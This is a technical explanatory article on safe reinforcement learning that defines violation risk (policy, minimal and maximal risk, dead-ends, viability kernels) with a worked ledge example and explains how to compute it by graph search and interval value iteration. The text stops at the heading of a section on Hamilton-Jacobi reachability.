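# Penalising states from which a constraint may later be violated: how violation risk is defined, computed and used in safe reinforcement learning

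## Why an agent must be warned before the violation happens

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each action it observes what follows and receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks that also have a rule the agent should not break, such as that a car must not hit a pedestrian or a tank must not overflow. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters during learning, after deployment or both. One approach gives every state a number for the chance that a violation will follow, and uses that number to lower the reward before a violation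 happens.

### States, rewards and a limit on cost

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after that action. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions using a policy, written π, which may specify one action for each state or give each action a probability.

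The total reward of a run is its return. Rewards that come later may count for less: a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. With γ = 1 there is no discounting. The value function is the expected return from a state under a given policy,

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s ],

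and Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy from then on. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that makes this expected sum as large as possible.

An agent has to get from a start S to a goal G. It can take the road W, which always leads to G and gives a total reward of 8. Or it can take the ledge L, which leads to G with probability 0.9 and gives a total reward of 10 if the agent gets there. With probability 0.1 the agent slips from the ledge to D, a spot over the edge with no way back up. At each step in D, it falls to X, the violation, with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays in D. Rewards are not discounted, and X itself gives no reward.

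| From | Next state | Probability | Total reward if the run ends there |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, by the road | W, then G | 1 | 8 |
| S, by the ledge | L | 1 | – |
| L | G | 0.9 | 10 |
| L | D | 0.1 | – |
| D | X | 0.5 at each step | 0 |
| D | D | 0.5 at each step | – |

The expected reward is 8 for the road and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the ledge, so an agent that maximises it takes the ledge and falls about once in ten trips. The agent has learned correctly, but the reward has no term for X.

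The standard way to supply one is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the agent must maximise its expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d. If the cost is 1 on entering X and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost of taking the ledge is the probability of a fall, 0.1. With d = 0.05, the agent cannot always take the ledge, but it can stay within the limit by tossing a coin at S and taking the ledge half the time, which earns 8.5 on average.

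To solve such problems, most algorithms subtract a weighted cost from the reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form, r − λc, where the multiplier λ sets how much each unit of cost reduces the reward. The algorithm raises λ while the expected cost exceeds the limit d and lowers it when the expected cost is below d.

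Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still produce isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The coin-tossing agent satisfies its constraint even though it ends one trip in twenty at X. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast such limits with constraints that must hold at every step, which are harder for a learner and which engineers often enforce with an external filter on the agent's actions.

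### What goes wrong when only the violation costs anything

The agent on the ledge receives the penalty λ only at X, however large λ is. Most trips never incur the penalty, and when one does, the choice that mattered was made much earlier, at S.

Suppose the agent learns by the simplest temporal-difference updates, which move the estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state. The first fall changes only the estimate for D. The estimate for L changes only when the agent next slips from L to D, and the estimate for choosing the ledge at S changes only on the ledge trip after that. The agent slips on one in ten ledge trips on average, so about twenty trips and two falls happen before the penalty affects the estimate for choosing the ledge, the only decision that could have prevented the falls.

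Longer delays make this much worse. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps by which rewards are delayed. The main alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, averages the returns of whole runs instead of passing estimates from state to state, but its estimates have high variance, which delay also increases.

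Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a cost of 1 for a dangerous action and 0 for any other reaches the agent only after the dangerous action. The agent therefore needs many dangerous samples to learn from. Once it stops violating the constraint, it stops receiving the signal and, by their account, loses what it had learned about the danger. The argument is probably strongest for agents that learn only from their recent behaviour, since a stored record of past violations would weaken it.

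Experiments support the general complaint. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) trained two standard constrained learners, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, in Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots move among hazards. With the cost limit at zero, both kept violating the constraint even after their policies had settled. Averaging cannot explain this, because costs are never negative and an average of zero therefore allows no violations. When the limit was lowered to −1.0, CPO stopped violating the constraint but lost much of its reward, and PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as before.

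He and colleagues then replaced the late cost with one that penalises any step that brings the agent nearer to the closest hazard. CPO quickly reached zero violations but again lost reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero and kept a satisfactory reward. The earlier signal helps, but distance is a crude signal because a robot that passes a hazard under full control is penalised for approaching it, just like one that is about to hit it.

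A more recent experiment separates the timing of the cost from its total. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses only recorded runs, 5,000 from a simulated highway and 5,000 from a robot arm. Each unsafe run had a single mark at its first unsafe step, which on the highway meant coming within a distance of 0.2 of another vehicle. These marks were used to train a cost critic, a learned function that estimates the cost still to come. Its estimates stayed near zero almost everywhere, including in states already dangerously close to other vehicles.

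To fix this, they trained a second network to predict, from the run so far, whether the run would end in a violation, and used the change in that prediction as each step's cost. The new costs in a run still add up to the original cost, so in theory the permitted policies and the best policy among them stay the same. With perfect predictions, each step's cost would equal how much the step raised the probability of an eventual violation. In the ledge example, the choice at S would get a cost of 0.1, the slip 0.9, and the fall 0, because the fall was already certain by then.

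Gelo and colleagues report that violations fell roughly fivefold. Since the optimum was unchanged, the gain presumably comes from an easier estimation problem. They also found no statistically significant loss of reward, but with only a few training runs per method, the test could have missed a modest loss. The predictor learns correlations, so it can identify a risky situation without identifying the action that caused it.

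L and D deserve attention even though the agent breaks no rule in either. D is a doomed state, which is not yet a violation but from which every policy eventually leads to one with certainty. The violation comes after two steps on average. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such states irrecoverable and give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop, even if it brakes immediately. A second car, further back, can still slow down, but a penalty on contact alone treats the two cars the same until impact.

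Nine in ten trips through L end without harm, so someone who had watched only a few would call it safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) uses the term "potentially unsafe" for states that appear safe but lead to unsafe regions with non-zero probability, and argues that an agent must identify these as well as the unsafe ones. In the example, the agent's only decision is at S, where it compares L with W. If L already has a violation probability of 0.1 attached to it and W has 0, the agent can take the danger into account on every trip, including the nine in ten on which nothing happens.

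This number is the violation risk, the probability that a violation occurs at some later time. It depends on an assumption about the agent's future actions, but that assumption hardly matters here because the agent has no actions left to choose after S. Thomas and colleagues note that an agent without a model of its environment must typically experience some violations before it learns to avoid them, so a risk estimate is more likely to prevent later falls than the first one.

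### Risk as the probability of entering an error state

Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, defined a separate function for this probability. Geibel used "risk" to mean the probability of entering what the paper calls a fatal state, whereas earlier work in reinforcement learning had mostly used it for the variance of the return. Geibel then sought the best policy whose risk stays below a user-chosen threshold.

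Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) developed the idea in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, using the term "error states". Their motivating example is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure gets too high. The return measures the plant's yield, and they considered it inappropriate to use the same number to account for an explosion that may kill people. They also had a practical objection to giving error states a large negative reward, which is that an optimal policy will generally avoid those states, but the designer still does not know how likely an error is.

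Under a policy π, the risk of a state is

ρ(s) = P( the agent enters an error state at some time | start in s ).

Geibel and Wysotzki express the risk ρ, the probability that an episode contains an error, as a return so that ordinary reinforcement learning methods can compute it. They add an extra final state and a second signal, separate from the reward, which is 1 when the agent passes from an error state into the final state and 0 at every other step. An episode ends at its first error, so the undiscounted sum of this signal is 1 if the episode contains an error and 0 otherwise. The expected value of the sum is therefore ρ, and an agent can learn it as it learns a value function.

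The task is then to maximise V while keeping ρ at or below a threshold ω. Their algorithm maximises the weighted difference

ξV(s) − ρ(s)

and adjusts the weight ξ as it goes. It starts at ξ = 0, where only risk counts, which shows whether the agent can find any policy that meets the threshold. Then it raises ξ in small steps until the risk passes ω. On the ledge example the road scores 8ξ and the ledge 9ξ − 0.1, so the preferred route switches at ξ = 0.1. With ω = 0.05 the risk at S would jump from 0 to 0.1 at that point, and the algorithm would keep the road. It would not find the coin toss, because Geibel and Wysotzki restrict the search to policies without randomness.

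If value and risk have the same discount factor, maximising this difference with a fixed weight gives, in principle, the same policies as a late penalty that adds −1/ξ to the reward on entry into an error state. The separate risk function also gives the designer an estimate of the risk itself, which can be compared with ω to set the weight. Surveys therefore classify the work differently. García and Fernández list it under weighted sums of return and risk, while Kushwaha and colleagues list it under constraints.

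The main experiment concerns a feed tank that supplies a distillation column. At each of 16 time steps, a controller chooses the outflow from 21 values between 0.55 and 1.05, and the reward is minus the squared deviation of the outflow from 0.8. The inflow is random, heavy at first and light later. The tank level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. If the outflow is held at 0.8, average inflow raises the level to 0.74 in the first four steps, so slightly higher inflow would push it over the limit. To prevent this, the controller has to give up some reward by releasing more than 0.8 before the level nears the limit.

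Geibel and Wysotzki compared their results with those of Li and colleagues, who had solved the same problem in 2002 by mathematical programming, assuming a known linear model and Gaussian inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent learned from simulated runs and needed neither assumption. It had two versions, a closed-loop controller that observes the tank level and an open-loop controller that does not. The figures are total squared deviations from the ideal outflow, so smaller is better.

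| Controller | Permitted violation probability 0.2 | Permitted violation probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, closed loop | 0.00758 | 0.02 |
| Learned, open loop | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The closed-loop controller did clearly better than the solution of Li and colleagues at both levels, but it had information that their open-loop plan did not use. The learned open-loop controller is a fairer comparison, and it did somewhat better than their plan at 0.2 but worse at 0.1.

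A third comparison separates the two senses of risk. Geibel and Wysotzki ran a method by Neuneier and Mihatsch that guards against bad returns. However cautiously they set it, it learned a policy with an outflow of 0.8 at every step. That policy has a perfect return with no variance, but it ignores the tank level.

The algorithm is a heuristic. For a fixed weight ξ, it is guaranteed to converge when there are finitely many states and the value and the risk have the same discount factor. If the value is discounted and the risk is not, the learner may oscillate between policies. Discounting the risk as well prevents this but underestimates the true probability of a violation. When neural networks replace tables, as in the tank experiment, performance cannot be guaranteed in advance, though one can test the finished policy. In a harder version of the task, where the concentrations of two substances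 also had to stay within bounds, the lowest risk the learner reached was 0.062. A designer who had set a limit of 0.05 would have discovered at the first stage, with ξ still at zero, that the learner had found no policy that met it.

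## Four meanings of "could lead to a violation"

In the ledge example, an agent at S cannot fall if it takes the road, but it falls with probability 0.1 if it takes the ledge. Whether S has a "non-zero probability of a future violation" therefore depends on how the later actions are chosen. Researchers make different assumptions about this, but the difference is easy to miss because they use the same words, such as "safe", "unsafe" and "feasible".

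### Who chooses the later actions

If the agent follows a fixed policy π, the relevant probability is the policy risk ρ_π(s), which Geibel called the risk.

Two more numbers come from letting the policy vary:

ρ_min(s) = the smallest value of ρ_π(s) over all policies π,

ρ_max(s) = the largest value of ρ_π(s) over all policies π.

The minimal risk assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible from now on, and the maximal risk that it acts as dangerously as possible. Researchers who verify computer systems and network protocols use the same two numbers. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) defines them as the minimum and maximum probability of reaching a set of target states, and notes that some policy without randomness or memory always attains each of them. Tossing a coin at S let the agent earn more within its cost limit,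 but it cannot lower the minimal risk.

"This state could lead to a violation" can then mean any of four things:

1. **ρ_max(s) > 0.** Some way of acting leads to a violation with positive probability.
2. **ρ_π(s) > 0.** The agent's own policy leads to a violation with positive probability.
3. **ρ_min(s) > 0.** Even the safest policy leads to a violation with positive probability.
4. **ρ_min(s) = 1.** Every policy leads to a violation with certainty, so the state is doomed.

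The policy risk always lies between the minimal and maximal risk, so a state that meets one condition in the list also meets every condition above it. For an agent that takes the ledge with probability q, the example gives the following results.

| State | Minimal risk | Policy risk | Maximal risk | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| S | 0 | 0.1q | 0.1 | 1, and 2 if q > 0 |
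| L | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | all four |

The three risks differ only at S, because it is the only state where the agent still has a choice. The minimal risk of S is 0, since the agent can take the road, so this value does not show the risk of taking the ledge. One can also define minimal risk for a state and action together, as Thomas and colleagues do, by fixing the next action and assuming the safest behaviour after it. At S this gives 0.1 for the ledge and 0 for the road.

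### What each definition picks out

In most environments, far too many states have a maximal risk above zero. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim et al., 2021) describes a robot that can drive forwards, drive backwards or stand still on a shelf. If it crosses the edge, it falls and breaks on the ground. The robot could drive off from anywhere on the shelf except the far end, where in the paper's model it stops for good. So the maximal risk is 1 almost everywhere, and it is the same a centimetre from the edge as a metre away.

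Noise makes this worse, because bad luck alone may then be enough to cause a bad outcome. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, define a danger state as one from which a catastrophe is reachable in a small number of steps. They concede that if every state can follow every other, all states are danger states, but reply that physical environments are not like that. A parked car, for example, is not underwater one second later. This is reasonable, but the definition avoids the problem because it limits the number of steps. They also assume that the best policy rarely visits danger states, which a designer would have to know beforehand.

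Policy risk above zero is a narrower condition, but it changes as the agent learns. If the agent starts by choosing at random between road and ledge, S has a policy risk of 0.05. Once the agent always takes the road, the risk is 0, although the environment has not changed. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes this dependence on the policy explicit by defining a feasible set for each policy, which contains the states from which that policy never breaks a constraint.

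Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* that this dependence harms training. Their example is a novice driver who keeps leaving the road in narrow streets, concludes that narrow streets are dangerous, and so never gets the practice that would correct the mistake. They therefore train a separate recovery policy for safety alone and measure risk under that policy. The risk under the safest policy is never higher than under any other, so the same risk threshold leaves the agent at least as much room to explore.

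Policy risk is still useful because it better predicts what will happen if the agent keeps acting as it does now. The novice driver is in danger in a narrow street unless someone can take the wheel, and Zhang and colleagues provide for that by letting the recovery policy replace risky actions. Minimal risk is the better measure of what the situation still allows, but without such a backup it reflects skill that the agent may not have yet.

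When any minimal risk above zero makes a state unsafe, the label depends on neither the agent's skill nor the size of the risk. A state from which the safest policy fails once in a billion runs gets the same label as D. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies this strict standard in a simple setting, a row of slot machines that may cause damage when the agent pulls them. In the paper's "flawless" setting, any machine with a positive probability of damage is unsafe, and the agent discards it the first time damage occurs. If the probability is μ, this takes 1/μ pulls on average, or a billion pulls for a one-in-a-billion fault. The "relaxed" setting tolerates damage up to a chosen probability, so a single accident is not enough to show that a machine is unsafe, and the agent needs a statistical test.

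The strict label has the practical advantage that a designer can apply it without knowing the transition probabilities. Forejt and colleagues point out that finding the states where the minimal risk is exactly 0 or exactly 1 requires knowing only which transitions are possible. A designer who knows that an agent can slip from the ledge, but not how often, can therefore put the label on L.

Minimal risk equal to one has the opposite fault, because it applies to D, where the agent can no longer prevent a violation, but not to L or S. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) introduced such states to reinforcement learning as "dead-ends". *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) looked for them in the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, where a dead-end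 is a condition from which the patient will die whatever the treatment. The paper notes that the states just before a dead-end may be the most important to flag, because they may offer the last chance to act.

Their analysis also shows that a dead-end label misses some of the risk. They split the minimal risk of an action into three parts: the probability that it leads directly to a bad outcome, the probability that it leads directly to a dead-end, and the probability that neither happens but a bad outcome follows later despite the best treatment. For the ledge at S, these are 0, 0 and 0.1, so an agent that only checked whether its next step might end in a dead-end would miss this risk.

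Lipton and colleagues had the same problem in practice. When they set the number of steps in their definition too low, their danger signal was above zero only where a catastrophe was already inevitable, and it did not seem to help. The shortest route to X takes one step from D, two from L and three from S, so a signal must cover three steps to reach the decision at S.

### Why the definitions agree when nothing is random

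In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces one future from each state, so every policy risk is 0 or 1, and so is the minimal risk. "Minimal risk above zero" and "minimal risk equal to one" therefore describe the same states. The objections to each no longer apply, because no state has a one-in-a-billion risk, and a state just outside the doomed set always has an action that keeps the agent out of it.

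Control theorists call the set of states with minimal risk zero the viability kernel. Massiani and colleagues define it as the set of states from which some controller avoids failure for all time. In their example, the kernel is the shelf, and the air below and the ground are outside it. *FAITH* (2026), which also assumes deterministic dynamics, calls the same set the feasible set. The feasible set of a policy is different, because it contains only the states which that policy keeps safe, and it may be much smaller.

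Thomas and colleagues' irrecoverable states are the doomed states of a deterministic environment. The engineer specifies only the violations, since knowing which states are irrecoverable would require knowing the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues also assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, H*. A planner that looks far enough ahead can then recognise them all. D breaks this assumption because the agent may stay there for any number of steps before it falls.

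L has no counterpart in a deterministic environment. A violation is not inevitable from L, but no policy can rule one out. Fatemi and colleagues' medical work defines rescue states as well as dead-ends. From a rescue state, some course of treatment leads to recovery with probability one. Patients may be in neither kind of state. S and W are rescue states in this sense, while L is neither a rescue state nor a dead-end.

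Massiani and colleagues suggest extending their results to noisy systems with the invariance kernel, a stricter version of the viability kernel that takes disturbances into account. They also warn that this set may be empty, in which case a limit on the probability of failure would suit the problem better. Suppose, for example, that the task never ends and that every step carries at least a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation, whatever the agent does. A violation is then certain to happen eventually, so the set is empty, the minimal risk is 1 in every state, and the whole environment is doomed. Few designers would find that label useful, and the problem arises partly because the risk is measured over unlimited time.

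### Labels, horizons and discounting

Settling who chooses the later actions leaves three further decisions open, and each can change the verdict on a state.

Definitions of violation risk differ in whether they keep the probability of a violation or reduce it to a yes or no. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) argues for keeping the probability because, in a random environment, even the best policy has some chance of a violation from a large share of the states, which makes a strict yes-or-no test too conservative to be practical. Its reachability estimation function therefore gives each state the policy risk, which is the probability that a run from that state under a given policy contains a violation.

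Thomas and colleagues give an intermediate definition in an appendix on random environments, where they call a state p-irrecoverable if its minimal risk is at least p. On the ledge, any p up to 0.1 covers both L and D, and any higher p covers D alone. Fatemi and colleagues show the effect of the threshold on a small grid where, in some areas, the agent drifts towards danger with probability 0.4 at each step. A threshold of 0.7 on the estimated minimal risk picked out most of the dead-ends despite learning errors, and a threshold of 0.2 gave earlier warning, while the agent could still escape. Choosing a threshold means judging how much risk is acceptable, and a yes-or-no label hides that judgement by fixing the threshold at zero or one.

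The risk also depends on the horizon, the number of steps considered. A finite horizon makes the endless noisy task manageable, because a one-in-a-billion chance of violation at each step adds up to only about one in a million over 1,000 steps. But a horizon that is too short leaves out risks that matter. The table gives the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps.

| Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | No limit |
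|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, by the ledge | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| L | 0 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |

With any finite horizon, D is no longer doomed in the strict sense, because its risk stays below 1. Recent work uses both finite and infinite horizons. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes constraints that require the agent to stay in a safe set for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) sets the same requirement over unlimited time and describes such problems as notoriously difficult, partly because the best policy may have to randomise and remember earlier states.

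The remaining decision is whether to discount the risk. Massiani and colleagues define a discounted risk which, in discrete time, is γ^t if the first failure comes at step t and 0 if the controller never fails. This risk is zero exactly when the controller is safe, so discounting doesn't affect tests of whether a risk is above zero, but it does affect tests of whether a violation is certain. With γ = 0.9, D's discounted risk, averaged over the random outcomes, is about 0.82 even though its violation is certain.

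Zhang and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment where every doomed state leads to a violation within H steps, a doomed state's discounted risk is at least γ^(H−1). With γ = 0.6 and H = 10, this minimum is about 0.01. In a random environment, a 1% chance of a violation on the next step gives nearly the same value, so the value alone does not indicate whether a violation is unlikely or certain but several steps away.

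Thomas and colleagues arrived at such settings when they tuned the methods they compared with their own on a simulated hopping robot, choosing a discount factor of 0.6 and a risk threshold of 0.3. Under the same formula, a certain violation three steps away scores 0.36 and one four steps away scores 0.22. A safety critic with perfect estimates would therefore allow actions that make a fall certain, as long as the fall was more than three steps away.

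The main concepts in the literature can now be set side by side.

| Concept | Later actions | Form | Horizon | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viability kernel (Massiani and colleagues) | safest | yes or no | unlimited | no |
| Discounted risk (Massiani and colleagues) | given controller | number | unlimited | yes |
| Irrecoverable state (Thomas and colleagues) | safest | yes or no | unlimited, with the delay assumed bounded | no |
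| Dead-end (Fatemi and colleagues) | safest | yes or no | to the end of the episode | no |
| Reachability estimation function (Ganai and colleagues) | given policy | probability | whole run | no |
| Danger state (Lipton and colleagues) | any | yes or no | a few steps | no |

Ganai and colleagues also define an "optimal" version of their function, which gives the policy risk of the policy with the least expected discounted cost. This can differ from the minimal risk because their cost measures how severe a violation is. Suppose one action leads to a violation of severity 1 with probability 0.5, and another to a violation of severity 10 with probability 0.1, both on the next step. The expected severities are 0.5 and 1, so the least-cost policy takes the first action and the "optimal" function returns 0.5, while the minimal risk is 0.1. In a deterministic environment the two risks are equal,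 because a policy has zero cost exactly when it has no violations.

Lipton and colleagues define danger states in one sense but predict them in another. By their definition, a state is a danger state if at least one short route from it leads to a catastrophe, so the definition concerns maximal risk. However, the network that predicts danger learns from the states the agent visited shortly before its own catastrophes, so its output reflects the risk of the policies the agent has followed. If a state is close to a catastrophe but the agent has always passed through it safely, it would be a danger state by the definition, but the network would learn to classify it as safe.

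## Computing the risk when the model is known

An engineer who knows the states, the actions and every transition probability P(s′ | s, a) can compute the violation risk before the agent acts. Checking whether the risk is zero requires only a search through the possible transitions, while computing its size requires repeated averaging over the possible next states. Both take a great deal of computation when the state consists of many continuous quantities, so engineers often compute a safety margin or a bound instead.

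### Searching backwards from the violation

A backward search finds the states with maximal risk above zero. It starts with the set {X} and repeatedly adds every state that has some action which may lead into the set in one step, until there is nothing left to add. On the ledge example, the first round adds D, the second adds L, and the third adds S, because the agent may choose the ledge there. No transition leads into S, so the search ends. W and G stay outside the set, so their maximal risk is 0.

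An elimination procedure finds the states whose minimal risk is zero. It starts with all states except X and repeatedly removes any state where every action may lead outside the remaining set. It removes D in the first round and L in the second. S stays because the road leads to W, which is still in the set. W and G also stay, if G, where the run ends, is treated as leading back to itself. The result, {S, W, G}, is the largest violation-free set in which every state has an action whose possible successors all lie in the set. An agent that starts in this set and keeps choosing such actions never reaches X.

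Both searches amount to measuring a distance to the violation, as Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. The distance is 0 at a violation, and elsewhere

d(s) = 1 + opt over actions a of ( min over possible successors s′ of d(s′) ).

If "opt" is a minimum, the agent heads for the violation, and the distance is infinite exactly where the maximal risk is 0. If it is a maximum, the agent avoids the violation for as long as it can, and the distance is infinite exactly where the minimal risk is 0. D and L have distances 1 and 2 in both cases. The distance of S is 3 with the minimum and infinite with the maximum.

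Finding the doomed states takes one more search. A state is doomed if no route leads from it to a state whose minimal risk is zero, so the engineer searches backwards from those states, {S, W, G}, without passing through X. L can reach G, but D cannot reach any of the three, so only D is doomed.

These searches need only a complete list of possible transitions, not their probabilities. If the engineer leaves out the slip, the searches classify L as perfectly safe. Each search needs to examine every transition only about once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions.

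### Value iteration for the size of the risk

Let m_h(s) be the minimal risk within h steps. It is 1 at a violation for every h. At any other state m₀(s) = 0, and for larger h

m_h(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m_{h−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. This is value iteration, which computes the values for h steps from those for h − 1 steps in one sweep over all states. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this definition, and they take the sum for a single action, before the minimum, as the risk of that action.

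L has only one action, so there is no minimum to take, and the recursion gives the same finite-horizon risks as before: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0 for h = 1, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for h = 2 and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for h = 3. For horizon h, the risk is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^(h−1)), which rises towards 0.1 as h grows.

A horizon of one step therefore gives L the same value as the road. The elimination shows in advance how long the horizon must be to avoid this, because the round that removes a state is the smallest h at which its minimal risk is above zero. For L this is h = 2, where the computed value is still only half the true risk. The error can also reverse a decision. If an action's risk may be at most 0.05, the ledge at S passes at h = 3, where its computed risk is 0.05, and fails at h = 4, where it is 0.075.

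A short horizon can make an action that only delays a violation appear safe. Suppose one action has a 5% chance of causing a violation on the next step and no danger afterwards, while another makes a violation certain, but only after ten steps. With h = 5 their risks are 0.05 and 0, so the policy with the lowest five-step risk chooses the second action, even though it guarantees a violation.

Small changes to the recursion give the other kinds of risk. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the maximal risk. Ji and Filieri (2023) limit this risk in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, where a model passes only if no policy's risk exceeds the limit. The ledge example would fail a limit of 0.05 even though the road is safe. For the policy risk, Ganai and colleagues average over the actions the policy would choose, again setting the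 value to 1 at a violation.

These recursions count only the first violation. If a task continues after a violation, adding up violations would give their expected number, which can exceed 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) avoids this by adding to the state a marker that is 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards, and multiplying the cost by this marker. It then collects all states whose minimal risk is at most a tolerance α.

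### Why the iteration must not stop too early

A violation within h steps is also a violation within unlimited time, so m_h never exceeds the unlimited risk, and value iteration approaches that risk from below. An underestimate is a cautious error when the value measures an agent's chance of reaching a goal, but it is dangerous when the value is a risk, because it makes a state look safer than it is.

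Programs commonly stop when a sweep changes the values very little, but the values may still be far from correct. Suppose the agent falls from D with probability 0.001 per step instead of 0.5. The first sweep raises the value of D from 0 to 0.001. A program that stops once no value changes by more than 0.001 would stop there and report a risk of 0.001 for D, even though the agent is certain to fall from it eventually, and a risk of 0 for L. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) makes the general point that an approximation from one side doesn't show how far away the true value is.

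Interval iteration also runs the same recursion from above, which gives an upper bound on the risk. For this run, the engineer first sets states whose minimal risk is zero to 0, then starts every other state at 1. The table shows both calculations for the original example.

| Sweeps | D, from below | D, from above | L, from below | L, from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
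| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 1 | 0.0875 | 0.1 |

The true risk lies between the two values after every sweep, so the engineer can stop at any time and know the largest possible error. Once the gap is below 2ε in every state, the midpoint is within ε of the true risk.

The zero-risk states must be set to 0. Because G leads only to itself, a starting value of 1 there would never change, and the upper value for L would also stay at 1. A value of 1 in every state always satisfies the recursion, but the true risk is the smallest solution. Chatterjee and colleagues use the known result that, for the minimal risk, fixing the zero-risk states leaves only one solution.

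Calculating the maximal risk requires one more correction. Suppose the agent could also wait at S. Its maximal risk would still be 0.1, but the upper value would stay at 1, because waiting leads back to a state whose value is 1. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) guarantees that the two calculations converge to the same value only when there are no end components, which are groups of states in which an agent can remain forever. Model checkers, the programs that carry out these calculations, therefore first merge each end component into a single state.

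*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) takes less computation. It runs ordinary value iteration, uses the result to guess slightly higher values, and then checks whether the guesses are upper bounds. A single sweep proves that they are if it raises no value. With guesses of 1 for D and 0.12 for L, a sweep gives 1 and 0.1, so both guesses are upper bounds. A guess of 0.98 for D fails the check, because the sweep raises it to 0.99.

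Chatterjee and colleagues turn this test into a certificate that a separate, formally verified program can check, partly because rounding errors alone can invalidate a bound. One of their remedies is to round every result down when computing the lower bound and up when computing the upper bound.

The graph searches also reduce the numerical work. In the version where the agent falls from D with probability 0.001, the lower value for D needs about 4,600 sweeps to reach 0.99. The search for doomed states establishes that D's value is 1 without any sweeps, and one sweep then gives L its exact value of 0.1. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes existing tools that combine the two methods in the same way, using graph analysis to identify states with probability 0 or 1 and mostly value iteration to compute the remaining probabilities.

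A sweep examines every action in every state and every state that action may lead to, so it takes at most |A| × |S|² multiplications for |A| actions and |S| states, and far fewer when each action has only a few possible outcomes. The main obstacle is usually the number of states, since ten variables with ten values each give ten billion. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the risk of every action once, before training, and say that their tool is restricted to small state spaces because it stores each state explicitly. Rieder and colleagues say that a shield, a component that blocks actions whose risk is too high, typically has thousands of states.

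Pranger and Könighofer reduce the problem by keeping only the variables that matter for safety. If another actor's behaviour is unknown, they treat that actor as an opponent who tries to cause a violation. This replaces the unknown probabilities with a worst case, which is also the usual approach for continuous systems.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability in continuous environments

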